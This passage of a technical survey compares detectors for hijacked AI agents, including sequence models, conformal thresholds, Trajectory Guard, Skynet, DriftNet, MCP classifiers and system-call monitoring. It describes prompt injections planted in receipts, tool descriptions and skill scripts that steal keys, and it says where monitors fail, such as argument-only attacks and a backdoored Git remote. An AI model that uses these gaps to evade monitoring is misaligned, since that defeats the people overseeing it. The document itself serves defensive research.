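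DeepLog ranks the possible keys by probability and accepts the actual key if it is among the top $K$. According to *LogGPT* (2023), a sequence counts as abnormal if its keys fall outside the top $K$ several times. *ClusterLog* (2023) uses DeepLog's sequence model with ten previous keys as input and accepts the nine most probable continuations. The expense assistant has only five tools, so the top nine would include all of them and no call would be flagged.

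Suppose that after read_file the assistant has called create_report 85% of the time, read_file again 13% of the time and send_mail 2% of the time. A call's improbability is its term in the next-step training loss, $-\ln p(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$, which is 0.16, 2.04 and 3.91 for the three continuations. With $K = 2$, the detector accepts the second receipt and rejects the missing report in trace A. A window baseline built from the same data would accept both, because it records only whether a continuation has ever occurred. Trace A contains only one rejected call, so a rule that requires several would not flag it. Flagging a trace for a single improbable call would catch trace A, but it would also raise more false alarms on long traces, which offer more chances for a rare but harmless call.

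For cases like trace B, where only an argument changes, DeepLog has a second LSTM that models the variable parts of each message together with the time since the previous message (*Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, 2023). An equivalent for agents would have to judge whether a recipient's address is plausible, which is harder than judging whether a duration is plausible.

### Setting a threshold from benign scores

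A score of 3.91 or 0.76 doesn't by itself justify an alert. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, which presents a software package for this problem, points out that most detectors leave the choice of threshold to the user's judgement. Conformal calibration replaces that judgement with a count. The operator sets aside $n$ benign traces that played no part in training, scores them, and computes for each new trace

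$$p(\tau) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : f(\tau_i) \geq f(\tau)\}}{n + 1}.$$

This p-value is small when few of the calibration traces score as high as the new one.

With 999 calibration traces and a limit of $p \leq 0.01$, the detector flags a new trace if at most nine calibration traces score as high or higher, which places the new trace in the top ten of all 1,000. Suppose the new trace is benign and exchangeable with the calibration traces, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 traces could have arrived is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new trace is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values* (2024) notes, but an agent whose behaviour changes over time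 will still violate it.

The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, good or bad. A detector that assigns random scores would still flag 1% of benign traces, but it would catch only 1% of attacks. The calculation therefore controls false alarms but gives no information about recall.

The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and its long-run false-positive rate may be higher or lower. With 999 calibration traces, nine sets out of ten give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 99, the limit is the highest calibration score, and the range is 0.05% to 3%. With fewer than 99, no trace can reach $p \leq 0.01$, however strange it is.

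Calibration traces should be separate from the training data because a model usually fits the traces it was trained on better than new ones. Zhang and colleagues instead set Skynet's threshold from its training scores, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%. Skynet flagged five of 562 held-out benign traces (0.89%), so reusing the training data did no obvious harm. But with only five false positives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 2%.

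Scoring a session while it is still running requires a different calibration. If the monitor recomputes the score after each of ten steps, and each score has a 1% chance of crossing the limit on a benign trace, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 10%. The operator can avoid this by recording the highest score each calibration trace reaches and setting the limit from those values. Skynet can score sessions step by step, and Zhang and colleagues report an average delay of about 0.1 seconds at the twentieth step, but they don't report a separate false-positive rate for this mode.

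Labelled attacks allow other ways to set the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training traces, which fixes recall on the training data but does not control the false-positive rate. Another common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score on a validation set. F1 depends on precision, so the best threshold depends on the proportion of validation traces that are bad, and it may work poorly for an agent that is rarely attacked.

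### Comparing a trace with its task

All the rules so far compare a trace only with other traces, so they miss some mistakes. If an employee asks for a summary of unread mail and the assistant files an expense claim instead, the trace may exactly match the usual routine for filing a claim. Trajectory Guard, which Advani introduced in January 2026, also compares the trace with the user's request.

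It has two networks, or towers. The task tower turns an embedding of the request into a vector $v_t$ of 128 numbers. In the trajectory tower, a GRU reads the embedded steps and summarises them in a vector $v_s$ of the same size, and a second GRU tries to rebuild the steps from that summary. Training minimises

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \lVert v_t - v_s \rVert - \lVert v_t - v_{s'} \rVert + 1\right) + 0.5\,L_{\text{rec}},$$

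where $v_{s'}$ is the summary of a trace that belongs to another task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error.

The first term is a triplet loss, which is zero when the wrong trace is at least 1 further from the request than the right trace is. If the wrong trace is at a distance of 1.9 and the right trace at 0.6, the loss is zero. If the wrong trace is at 1.2 instead, the loss is 0.4. This term trains the network to recognise whether a plan suits its task, while the reconstruction term trains it on which steps usually appear and in what order. The methods section does not include a formula for combining the two into a score at test time, although a similar weighted sum would be the natural choice.

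Advani trained the model on 5,752 good traces from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. Galileo contains lists of plain-language commands from businesses such as banks and telephone companies, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls. To make bad traces, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good ones. In one example, an agent looking up new music releases closes the music app. The synthetic part of the test set had 836 altered traces and 1,000 good ones.

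| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The first three detectors scored averaged step embeddings. The variational autoencoder is a reconstruction model that adds noise to the compressed vector during training. About 46% of the test traces were bad, so flagging every trace would have produced an F1 of 0.63. The isolation forest and the one-class SVM scored lower. Their precision was no higher than the share of bad traces, so on these vectors they did little better than picking traces at random. Advani blames the averaging, but the experiment changes both the encoding and the scoring rule, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

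In an ablation on a balanced validation set, training with the triplet loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, reconstruction alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92. This suggests that the triplet loss, which matches the trace to the task, and reconstruction, which models the trace's sequence, catch different errors.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to real failures, because GPT-5 wrote the anomalies. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity. The network trained only on good traces, but Advani used anomalies from the same GPT-5 procedure to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training, so Trajectory Guard doesn't work from benign data alone. The insertions may also be easy to detect because they make the trace longer. In both examples that Advani prints, the altered trace is two steps longer than the original, and the paper includes no baseline that uses length alone.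 A hijacked agent may also behave more coherently than these traces, since its steps serve the attacker's goal, whereas GPT-5 was told to write steps inconsistent with the rest.

Two external collections contain anomalies that GPT-5 didn't write. Trajectory Guard's recall was 0.86 on 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs from Who&When. Neither test included benign traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. Trajectory Guard may have flagged many of these traces because they came from unfamiliar systems. Running it on the 605 benign RAS-Eval traces that Zavrak later used could test this. On Advani's own synthetic test set, the published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 5% of the good traces.

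F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of eleven or more. The fixed-size summary may cause only part of this drop, since one to three inserted steps make up a smaller share of a long trace than of a short one.

Trajectory Guard scored a trace in 32 milliseconds on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. This was about 17 and 3.5 times faster than the fastest language model that Advani tested as a judge, which took 557 milliseconds through an online service. Zavrak's survey of earlier detectors lists Trajectory Guard as a rule-based system that can't generalise beyond predefined patterns, but Advani describes a trained neural network and no hand-written detection rules.

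### Where the benign test traces come from

Skynet's evaluation uses benign and bad traces from different sources. Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 benign traces of agents doing household chores, science exercises and online shopping in simulated environments, and held out 562 more for testing. The 808 bad traces came from three other benchmarks, which together cover attacks and ordinary failures.

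| Source of bad traces | Number | Skynet's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

A network could get many of these right by recognising which collection a trace came from. Collections differ in their tools and in how they record agents' roles and mark errors, and Skynet's graphs include such attributes. Its perfect recall on AgentErrorBench fits this explanation. One of the benchmark's 17 types of failure is hallucination, in which the model invents something, but Skynet's encoders don't receive the text in which the invention would appear. An invented fact can lead to an odd sequence of actions, but it would be surprising if it always did. Different environments can't fully explain the result, since two of AgentErrorBench's three environments also appear in the benign data.

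The first two benchmarks may be easy. Guardian, another graph-based detector in the comparison, also found every bad trace in them, with a false-positive rate of 0.18%, but it found only 18.3% of those in ATBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that using datasets from independent groups prevents a detector's designers from tailoring the test to it. That is an advantage, but the sources still differ. ATBench itself contains about 500 safe traces, and the share of them that Skynet flags would show how much of its success depends on the source.

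The results within ATBench are easier to interpret because all the traces come from one collection. Skynet found all 25 cases of malicious tool execution but only 57 of the 77 indirect prompt injections, or 74%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the injected traces are among those that most resemble benign ones, and recommend also checking the content.

### Learning from labelled attacks

A supervised classifier learns from benign and attacked traces together. Its simplest form, logistic regression, gives the score

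$$f(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w^{\top} z + b))},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that attacked traces score near 1 and benign ones near 0. Such a detector can learn to ignore harmless oddities. A claim in an unfamiliar currency will score low if unusual currencies didn't accompany attacks in the training data. The disadvantage is that the classifier may also give a low score to a new kind of attack.

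Labels can mark individual steps as well as whole traces. *TrajAD* (2026) treats agent auditing as a supervised task in which a model reads the user's instruction and the full trace, then predicts both a verdict and the step that went wrong. DriftNet, a transformer by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, uses more detailed step labels. Its trained part has fewer than two million parameters and two outputs. The first estimates the probability that the trace is compromised, and the second labels each step as benign, as the point where a planted instruction enters, as hijacked, or as containing an instruction that the agent resisted. Resisted instructions make up only 2.1% of steps, so errors on them are weighted much more heavily in training.

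Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 traces from AgentDrift and tested it on 1,722 others. The two sets shared no task templates. DriftNet's F1 was 0.983 at a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on six surface features, including the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and matches with a list of suspicious words. The table gives the share of each group that each detector flagged.

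| Test traces | Number | Surface features | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Hijacked for one or two steps | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Hijacked after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Benign but suspicious-looking | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet's advantage is largest for brief and delayed hijacks, in which most steps still serve the user. It also avoids flagging agents that read a planted instruction and ignored it, whereas the surface-feature detector often flags them because of the words in the instruction. DriftNet identified the step where the instruction entered in 98.7% of the attacked traces, so an analyst can start by reviewing the actions that followed.

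Of the 12 attacks it missed, 11 had a predicted probability below 0.12, and 12 of its 14 false alarms had one above 0.99. Moving the threshold a little would change almost nothing. Those 12 false alarms are 1.3% of the traces that should have passed, so a false-positive rate of 1% on this test set would require a threshold above 0.99. Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that users should recalibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities. They also read all the missed attacks and found no legible planted instruction at the labelled entry point in nine of the 12, so some of those misses probably reflect errors in the dataset.

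The dataset also limits what the high scores show. A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the traces, and each one is set in an invented world with its own user, company and contacts. Traces from the same world tend to have the same label. Predicting each world's most common training label classifies 86.9% of the test traces correctly, compared with 55% for always predicting the larger class. DriftNet's sentence encoder reads the names and addresses that identify these worlds, so part of DriftNet's accuracy may come from those details.

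Pinjari and Saint-Germain reply that knowing the world can't tell the network which step contains the attack. This is a good argument against the lookup as a full explanation, but the network could still be relying on how one language model typically writes planted instructions. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the architecture without the agent's stated thoughts and obtained an F1 of 0.973 on the same task-disjoint split. Their setup differed in other ways too, but the similar result suggests that DriftNet's performance doesn't depend on details of the original code. Because they used the same data, their result can't rule out that the performance depends on AgentDrift's invented worlds or its single generator.

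## Which part of the trace carries the signal?

DriftNet reads tool names, arguments and responses together, so you can't tell from its scores which of them it depends on. In a study of MCP traffic published in May 2026, Zavrak trained classifiers on the same traces, once with metadata features and once with content features, and compared how well each version separated attacked traces from benign ones.

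### The design of RAS-Eval

*RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) is the main source of data. It is a benchmark of 80 tasks for measuring how well live agents withstand attacks. One task is to check whether the user has any events in a certain hour. Abbasi and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind don't supply labelled data for training detectors. Zavrak therefore had to assemble the two classes from runs made for another purpose, and how those runs were produced affects most of the results.

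In RAS-Eval, the test software attacks an agent by replacing the arguments of a tool call, its response, or both, so the attacks don't have to persuade the model of anything at the outset. Fu and colleagues wrote two sets of attack text for each of 29 tools and combined them in every possible way across the tools that a task needs. A task with $n$ tools has $2n$ places to attack, so it can yield up to $2^{2n} - 1$ different attacks, which is 3 with one tool, 63 with three and 255 with four. After removing duplicates, they had 3,802 attacks.

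This arithmetic is probably why 81.9% of the attacks alter both arguments and responses. If each tool has one set of texts that replaces its arguments and another that replaces its response, 49 of the 63 combinations for a three-tool task (78%) change both arguments and responses, as do 225 of the 255 for a four-tool task (88%).

Fu and colleagues ran all the attacks on one model, GLM-4-Flash, and Zavrak took 3,797 attacked traces with at least one tool call from those runs. The 605 benign traces come from ordinary runs of the same tasks by eight models. Some of the attacked traces may contain little evidence of an attack, because Fu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 73%.

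### Metadata against content

Zavrak assigned 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, so that no task appeared in more than one set, and repeated this with three random assignments. The metadata version used tool names, response lengths and argument hashes, and the content version used sentence embeddings.

The GraphSAGE network reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Each test set had only 16 tasks, and the metadata result varied a good deal between repetitions (standard deviation 0.106), but the gap between the two results is much larger than that variation.

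Zavrak's explanation is that these attacks change what passes through the tools, not which tools the agent calls. But in Fu and colleagues' own results, agents left out at least one required tool in 76% of attacked runs, compared with 25% of runs without an attack. The two sets of runs aren't fully comparable, because the attacked runs come from one model and probably from tasks with more tools, which give the agent more to leave out. Still, the difference suggests that many attacked traces resemble trace A, in which the report is missing.

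A detector can recognise a missing call only if it has learned which calls the task requires. It hasn't learned this for unfamiliar tasks, so the low metadata score may partly reflect the strict split. Metadata might work better for the expense assistant, which does the same few tasks every day. Some attacks also require calls in a particular order, since an agent has to read a file before it can leak it, but attacks that only replace text don't.

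### Why the graph added little

Zavrak gave the content features to three graph networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a neural network that doesn't use the graph) and four classical classifiers. XGBoost builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A random forest averages the predictions of trees built independently. The table shows the results on RAS-Eval, averaged over the three repetitions.

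| Classifier | Uses the graph | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | no | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | no | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | no | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Graph convolutional network | yes | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| MLP | no | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Graph attention network | yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
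| Linear SVM | no | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

The MLP and the classical classifiers take the same 1,536 numbers as input, the mean and maximum of the embeddings across a trace's calls. Message passing made little difference. One of the three graph networks did slightly worse than the MLP, the other two did slightly better, and logistic regression matched the best graph network.

The way the attacks work suggests why. If the test software replaces a response, the evidence is in the text of that response, and the call's embedding contains that evidence before any message passing. Mixing in neighbouring calls adds information only when the attack is visible in the relation between calls. An attack on the arguments could break such a relation, for example if a message number no longer matches the one the search returned. But many ordinary arguments come from the user's request and not from an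 earlier response, so missing data-flow edges are common in benign traces too. Zavrak leaves open whether richer graphs, such as those recording dependencies between tools, would help.

It is harder to explain why the tree-based classifiers lead. One reason may be that a decision tree can react to a narrow range of values in a few coordinates, which would help it recognise a text that occurs repeatedly, and RAS-Eval has many such texts. Extra tuning isn't the reason, because Zavrak didn't tune any of the classical classifiers.

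### Memorising tasks and texts

Zavrak also tried the more common random split, in which traces of the same task can appear in both training and test data. A graph attention network's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content. Zavrak attributes the increase to task memorisation. Different tasks use different tools, so the classifier can learn which tools belong to which task.

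Knowing the task helps because some tasks have far more attacked traces than others. Suppose a one-tool task has 8 benign traces and 3 attacked ones, and a four-tool task has 8 benign traces and 255 attacked ones. A classifier that recognises only the task could score each trace by its task's share of attacked traces, 27% or 97%, and reach an AUROC of 0.74 without any information about what happened in the session. Some of this advantage may remain when the classifier is tested on tasks it wasn't trained on, because it can learn that long traces with many tools are usually attacked.

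The random split raised the score by 25.8 percentage points for metadata and 10.1 for content. Zavrak concludes from this that content features generalise better. However, content had much less room to improve, because its score was already 0.891, compared with 0.640 for metadata. The random split reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of about 14 for content (from 0.109 to 0.008) and only 3.5 for metadata (from 0.360 to 0.102). Content such as file names, dates and search terms can identify a task at least as well as its tools do.

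The classifier could also memorise attack texts, even when the data are split by task. Fu and colleagues used the same attack text every time a given tool appeared, so if a calendar tool occurs in both a training task and a test task, the same planted response may appear in both. Part of the 0.975 may therefore come from recognising a few dozen texts. A fairer test would keep all traces with the same attack text on one side of the split, but Zavrak doesn't report one.

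### Which attacks the content reveals

Recall depends strongly on what the attack changes. The following figures come from one of the three repetitions and use GraphSAGE with content features.

| What the attack replaces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The last figure is based on the detector finding 21 of 57 traces, so the true recall could plausibly be between 25% and 50%. Even 50% is far below the other two figures, as one would expect if replacing a single argument barely changes the embedding.

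Trace B poses the same problem if the monitor reads only the outgoing call. If it also reads the receipt with the planted line, it has a second clue, and the trace is closer to the attacks that change both arguments and responses. But if the instruction came from a poisoned tool description, which isn't part of the trace, the address is the only clue.

The content features did worse on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 curated traces, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. Zavrak could use all but one of them. The best classifier, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784, a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 21%. These results come from a random split, which is an easy test, so an easier split doesn't explain the higher scores on RAS-Eval. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to the short traces, with a median of two or three calls, and to the subtlety of the attacks. The traces also involve 2,084 different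 tools, about two for every trace, which gives a classifier little chance to learn what a given tool's arguments and responses normally look like.

Skynet detected 82.7% of ATBench's unsafe traces with a false-positive rate below 1%, but its benign traces came from other sources. Zavrak's classifiers had to separate safe from unsafe traces within ATBench. Although they were trained on labelled examples of both, they missed more unsafe traces and raised many more false alarms. The detectors are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast strengthens the suspicion that Skynet was partly distinguishing traces by their source.

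Zavrak's third test set merges RAS-Eval, ATBench and 832 benign traces from another collection, and XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986 on it. Since the added collection contains no attacks, a classifier can score well by learning to recognise traces from that collection. Zavrak warns of this and doesn't treat the result as evidence that mixing sources improves detection. None of these figures measures how a detector trained on one benchmark would perform on another.

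### Does the signal require labels?

All of these classifiers learned from labelled attacks. For an operator who has only benign traces, the evidence on whether the content also stands out without labels is discouraging.

Zavrak's contrastive pre-training on benign traces gave no reliable advantage, even when labels were very scarce. With 5% of RAS-Eval's labels, a pre-trained network reached an AUROC of 0.556, against 0.707 for one without pre-training. The pre-trained network was visibly ahead only on ATBench with 1% of the labels, where it scored 0.530 against 0.508 and both networks were close to chance.

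Zavrak didn't test a detector trained only on benign traces. The nearest evidence comes from Advani, whose isolation forest and one-class SVM performed near chance. This is probably because a sentence embedding captures many features of a text, including its topic and wording, and most of these vary harmlessly from task to task. A classifier trained on labelled traces can learn which differences to ignore.

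### Recognising the model instead of the attack

All the attacked traces in RAS-Eval come from GLM-4-Flash, but at most 80 of the 605 benign ones do. A detector that only recognised GLM-4-Flash would give a high score to every attacked trace and to no more than 13% of the benign ones. Its AUROC would be at least 0.93, which is higher than any of the three graph networks achieved.

Zavrak checked whether metadata allows such recognition. A classifier trained to pick out GLM-4-Flash's benign traces from their metadata had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. The check didn't cover the content features, where a model's style is more likely to show. Zavrak acknowledges this and adds that RAS-Eval has too few benign traces from GLM-4-Flash for a test on that model alone.

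The recall figures are limited evidence that GraphSAGE doesn't rely mainly on style. A detector that did should find the attacks on arguments about as easily as the others, and GraphSAGE didn't. The evidence is limited because the arguments are the only part of these traces that the model writes, and those attacks overwrite them. Running the same attacks on several models would be the most direct way to settle whether GraphSAGE relies mainly on style.

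### Records from below the tool call

Even features built from the complete content of tool calls leave out what happens while a call runs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. An agent is checking a bibliography using a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts written by someone else. An attacker has added an instruction to run a script called `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then carries out the expected check. The trace contains one command, which finished successfully, but the operating system's record shows a program opening the key file and connecting to the server.

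AgentSpy, a monitoring system built by Bühler and colleagues, records system calls and network traffic for the agent and every program it starts. Forrest and colleagues used system calls for the same purpose in 1996, but AgentSpy's security check uses fixed rules rather than a learned baseline. A rule might forbid the agent from reading a private key or contacting a host outside an approved list.

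Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five malicious scripts, which covered data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the backdoor, which adds a new destination to the Git settings. This change stays inside the agent's workspace and has no effect until someone sends code to that destination. The rules caught every attack that used the other four scripts and none that used the backdoor, so the 78% recall depends heavily on which scripts the test included.

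For comparing runs, Bühler and colleagues turn the same kind of record into counts of the commands that ran, the files that programs read or wrote and the hosts they contacted. Each resource has a share of all uses of its type in run $a$ and another in run $b$. If $m$ is the sum of the smaller of the two shares over all resources of a type, the similarity of the runs for that type is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, b) = \frac{m}{2 - m}.$$

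The similarity for each resource type equals 1 when both runs use the same resources in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The overall similarity is the average over the three types. In tests on 77 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, and sets that included runs of a different task averaged 0.30. Comparing files alone gave the largest average difference between the two kinds of set, but it failed to separate 12 tasks, while comparing all three types failed for only four.

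This test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose skills differed most. It also measures how well the record identifies a task, not an attack, so a classifier trained on such counts could memorise tasks, as Zavrak's did. The average of 0.60 shows how much a benign agent varies when it repeats the same task.

### How much the operating system adds

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what system calls add to the tool-call record. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container (an isolated environment on a computer), and recorded about 3,500 system-level events per session. The attacks included tampered tool servers, instructions planted in files and web pages, and harmful requests from the user.

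King and colleagues compared detectors on three views of each session. The application view covers the user's prompt, the tool descriptions, and the calls and their results. The kernel view covers system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system. The third view combines the two. XGBoost received 29 numbers for the application view, mostly counts and lengths, and 57 for the kernel view. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained for the task, received the application view as text and the kernel view as a short structured summary. The table gives AUROC first with every type of attack in the training data, then with the whole family under test left out.

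| Detector and test | Application view | Kernel view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known attacks | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| XGBoost, new attack family | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, known attacks | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new attack family | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

In the application view, reading the text gave no clear advantage over counting, unlike in Zavrak's result. One reason may be that many of these attacks make the agent or its tools do something extra, which changes the counts, whereas RAS-Eval's attacks replace text. Another may be that a new attack family comes with new wording, so the text a model learned to recognise in training no longer helps. RAS-Eval doesn't test this because its texts repeat.

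Adding the kernel view usually helped. On new attack families, seven of the ten detectors did best with both views, and the other three, including Llama, did best with the kernel view alone. The benefit varied with the attack. The following AUROCs for known attacks are averages over all ten detectors.

| Attack | Application view | Kernel view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool silently copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
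| A program reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Retrieved text contains a planted reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Text steers the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The silent copying leaves distinctive system calls but never appears in the tool-call record, so detectors that read only this record did little better than guessing. A planted reference changes text but leaves no distinctive system calls.

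The labels somewhat favour the kernel view. King and colleagues count a session as attacked only if a fixed test finds the attack's effect in the records, and for 70 of their 141 attack designs this test uses only system calls. To check for bias, they repeated the evaluation on new families with the 239 attacked sessions whose effects appear at least partly in the application record. The kernel view's lead grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42 for the three trained language models, so the labels probably don't explain the whole lead, at least for these models.

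The counts in the kernel view mostly distinguish attacked sessions from benign ones at the extremes. The median session started seven programs whether or not it was under attack. At the 99th percentile, benign sessions started 63 programs and attacked sessions started 23,453. An attack that needs only a handful of ordinary system calls is much harder to detect from these counts.

System calls can also reflect the agent's software. When King and colleagues tested on a different model and agent program, XGBoost with both views still reached 0.842, but TabPFN, a neural network for tables of numbers, fell to 0.662. They traced the drop to a count of temporary files, which the original agent program always created but the new one often didn't.

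Some attacks leave no sign in either view. King and colleagues include attacks that only falsify a tool's response in this group, and suggest detecting them with a classifier for response text. Zavrak's detector is such a classifier, and its recall on these attacks was 81.8%. It is unknown how much lower its recall would be on new attack texts.

Trace B would probably look normal in the kernel view too. The mail tool would start its usual program and connect to its usual mail server, and the new address would be hidden inside an encrypted message. If the mail tool runs on another company's server, the monitor has no access to its system calls.

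### The price in privacy

A monitor has to read the recipient's address to notice the changed recipient in trace B, and the receipt to notice the planted line. That receipt might be a hotel bill or a medical invoice. Zavrak accepts that metadata, with its AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option where an operator is not allowed to inspect content. Storing embeddings and deleting the text limits the exposure, but the encoder must still process the text first. A narrower compromise is to keep only a few extracted facts, such as whether the recipient is a known contact. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's four address features work this way, although DriftNet also reads the full text.

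Operating-system records don't necessarily protect private data any better. King and colleagues stored up to 256 bytes of each text argument in a system call, and their sample log includes the first lines of a credentials file that a program was reading. The record that Bühler and colleagues use to compare runs leaves out most operations on files that are already open, so it contains the names of files, programs and hosts but generally not file contents. File names and command lines can also be sensitive, though.

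Counts reveal the least about what employees send through the agent. The 57 kernel numbers that XGBoost uses contain no names or text, and a monitor could delete the raw log as soon as it has computed them. Using only these numbers, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.750 on new attack families. An operator mainly concerned about stolen credentials can therefore use them instead of reading everything employees send, but an operator concerned about misdirected mail has to let the monitor check at least the addresses.

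## Do test scores hold when attacks are rare and tools are new?

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from test sets with many attacks and with tools the detector was trained on. In deployment, attacks may be rarer and the tools may be new. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, DriftNet and Zavrak's classifiers. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to simulate rarer attacks. Six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. Only the evaluation of a detector named Praetor included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed relevant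 work.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on five of their own detectors. The behavioural detector is a logistic regression on their ten features, none of which identifies a tool, and the combined detector adds tool counts. The GRU reads the sequence of tool names and the same ten features, and the step-embedding detector is their version of DriftNet. The word detector is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the full text of a trace, giving more weight to those that are rare in other traces. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training traces.

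### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a share $\pi$ of sessions are hijacked, and a detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $q$. Its precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)\,q}.$$

The formula assumes that hijacked and benign sessions keep the same scores when hijacks become rarer, so that only the mix changes.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, and a detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. It would raise 16 true alerts and 196 false ones, a precision of about 0.075. The same detector would have a precision of 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and benign traces, and 0.96 on one with 86% attacked traces, as in Zavrak's main benchmark.

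The combined detector's results are close to this illustration. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, so an analyst would read about 12 false alerts for every true one.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
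| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 0.77 | 15 |

Dividing true alerts by false ones makes the requirement clearer:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{r}{q} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

At a 2% attack rate, the last factor is 1/49, so recall must be more than 49 times the false-positive rate for most alerts to be true. The combined detector's recall is only four times its false-positive rate, and the GRU's is about 15 times. To reach that threshold, a detector with a recall of 0.8 needs a false-positive rate below 1.6%.

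Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall by averaging precision over all thresholds, weighting each by the recall it adds. At a 2% attack rate, the combined detector's average precision was 0.232, compared with 0.022 for random scores. An analyst who reads only the highest-scoring sessions can therefore do better than 0.076.

The 2% rate is an assumption and doesn't come from field data. Abbasi and colleagues considered rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test sets determined the lower limit. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the combined detector's precision would be 0.004.

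The detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for an operator who needs few false alarms. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's security software for agents, which includes a classifier that scans text for attempts to override a model's instructions. The classifier's first version had an AUROC of 0.987 on English text, and the larger model in the second version had 0.980. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. If 2% of the texts were attacks, precision at that rate would be about 0.30 for the first version and 0.67 for the second.

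### Which benign traces the test contains

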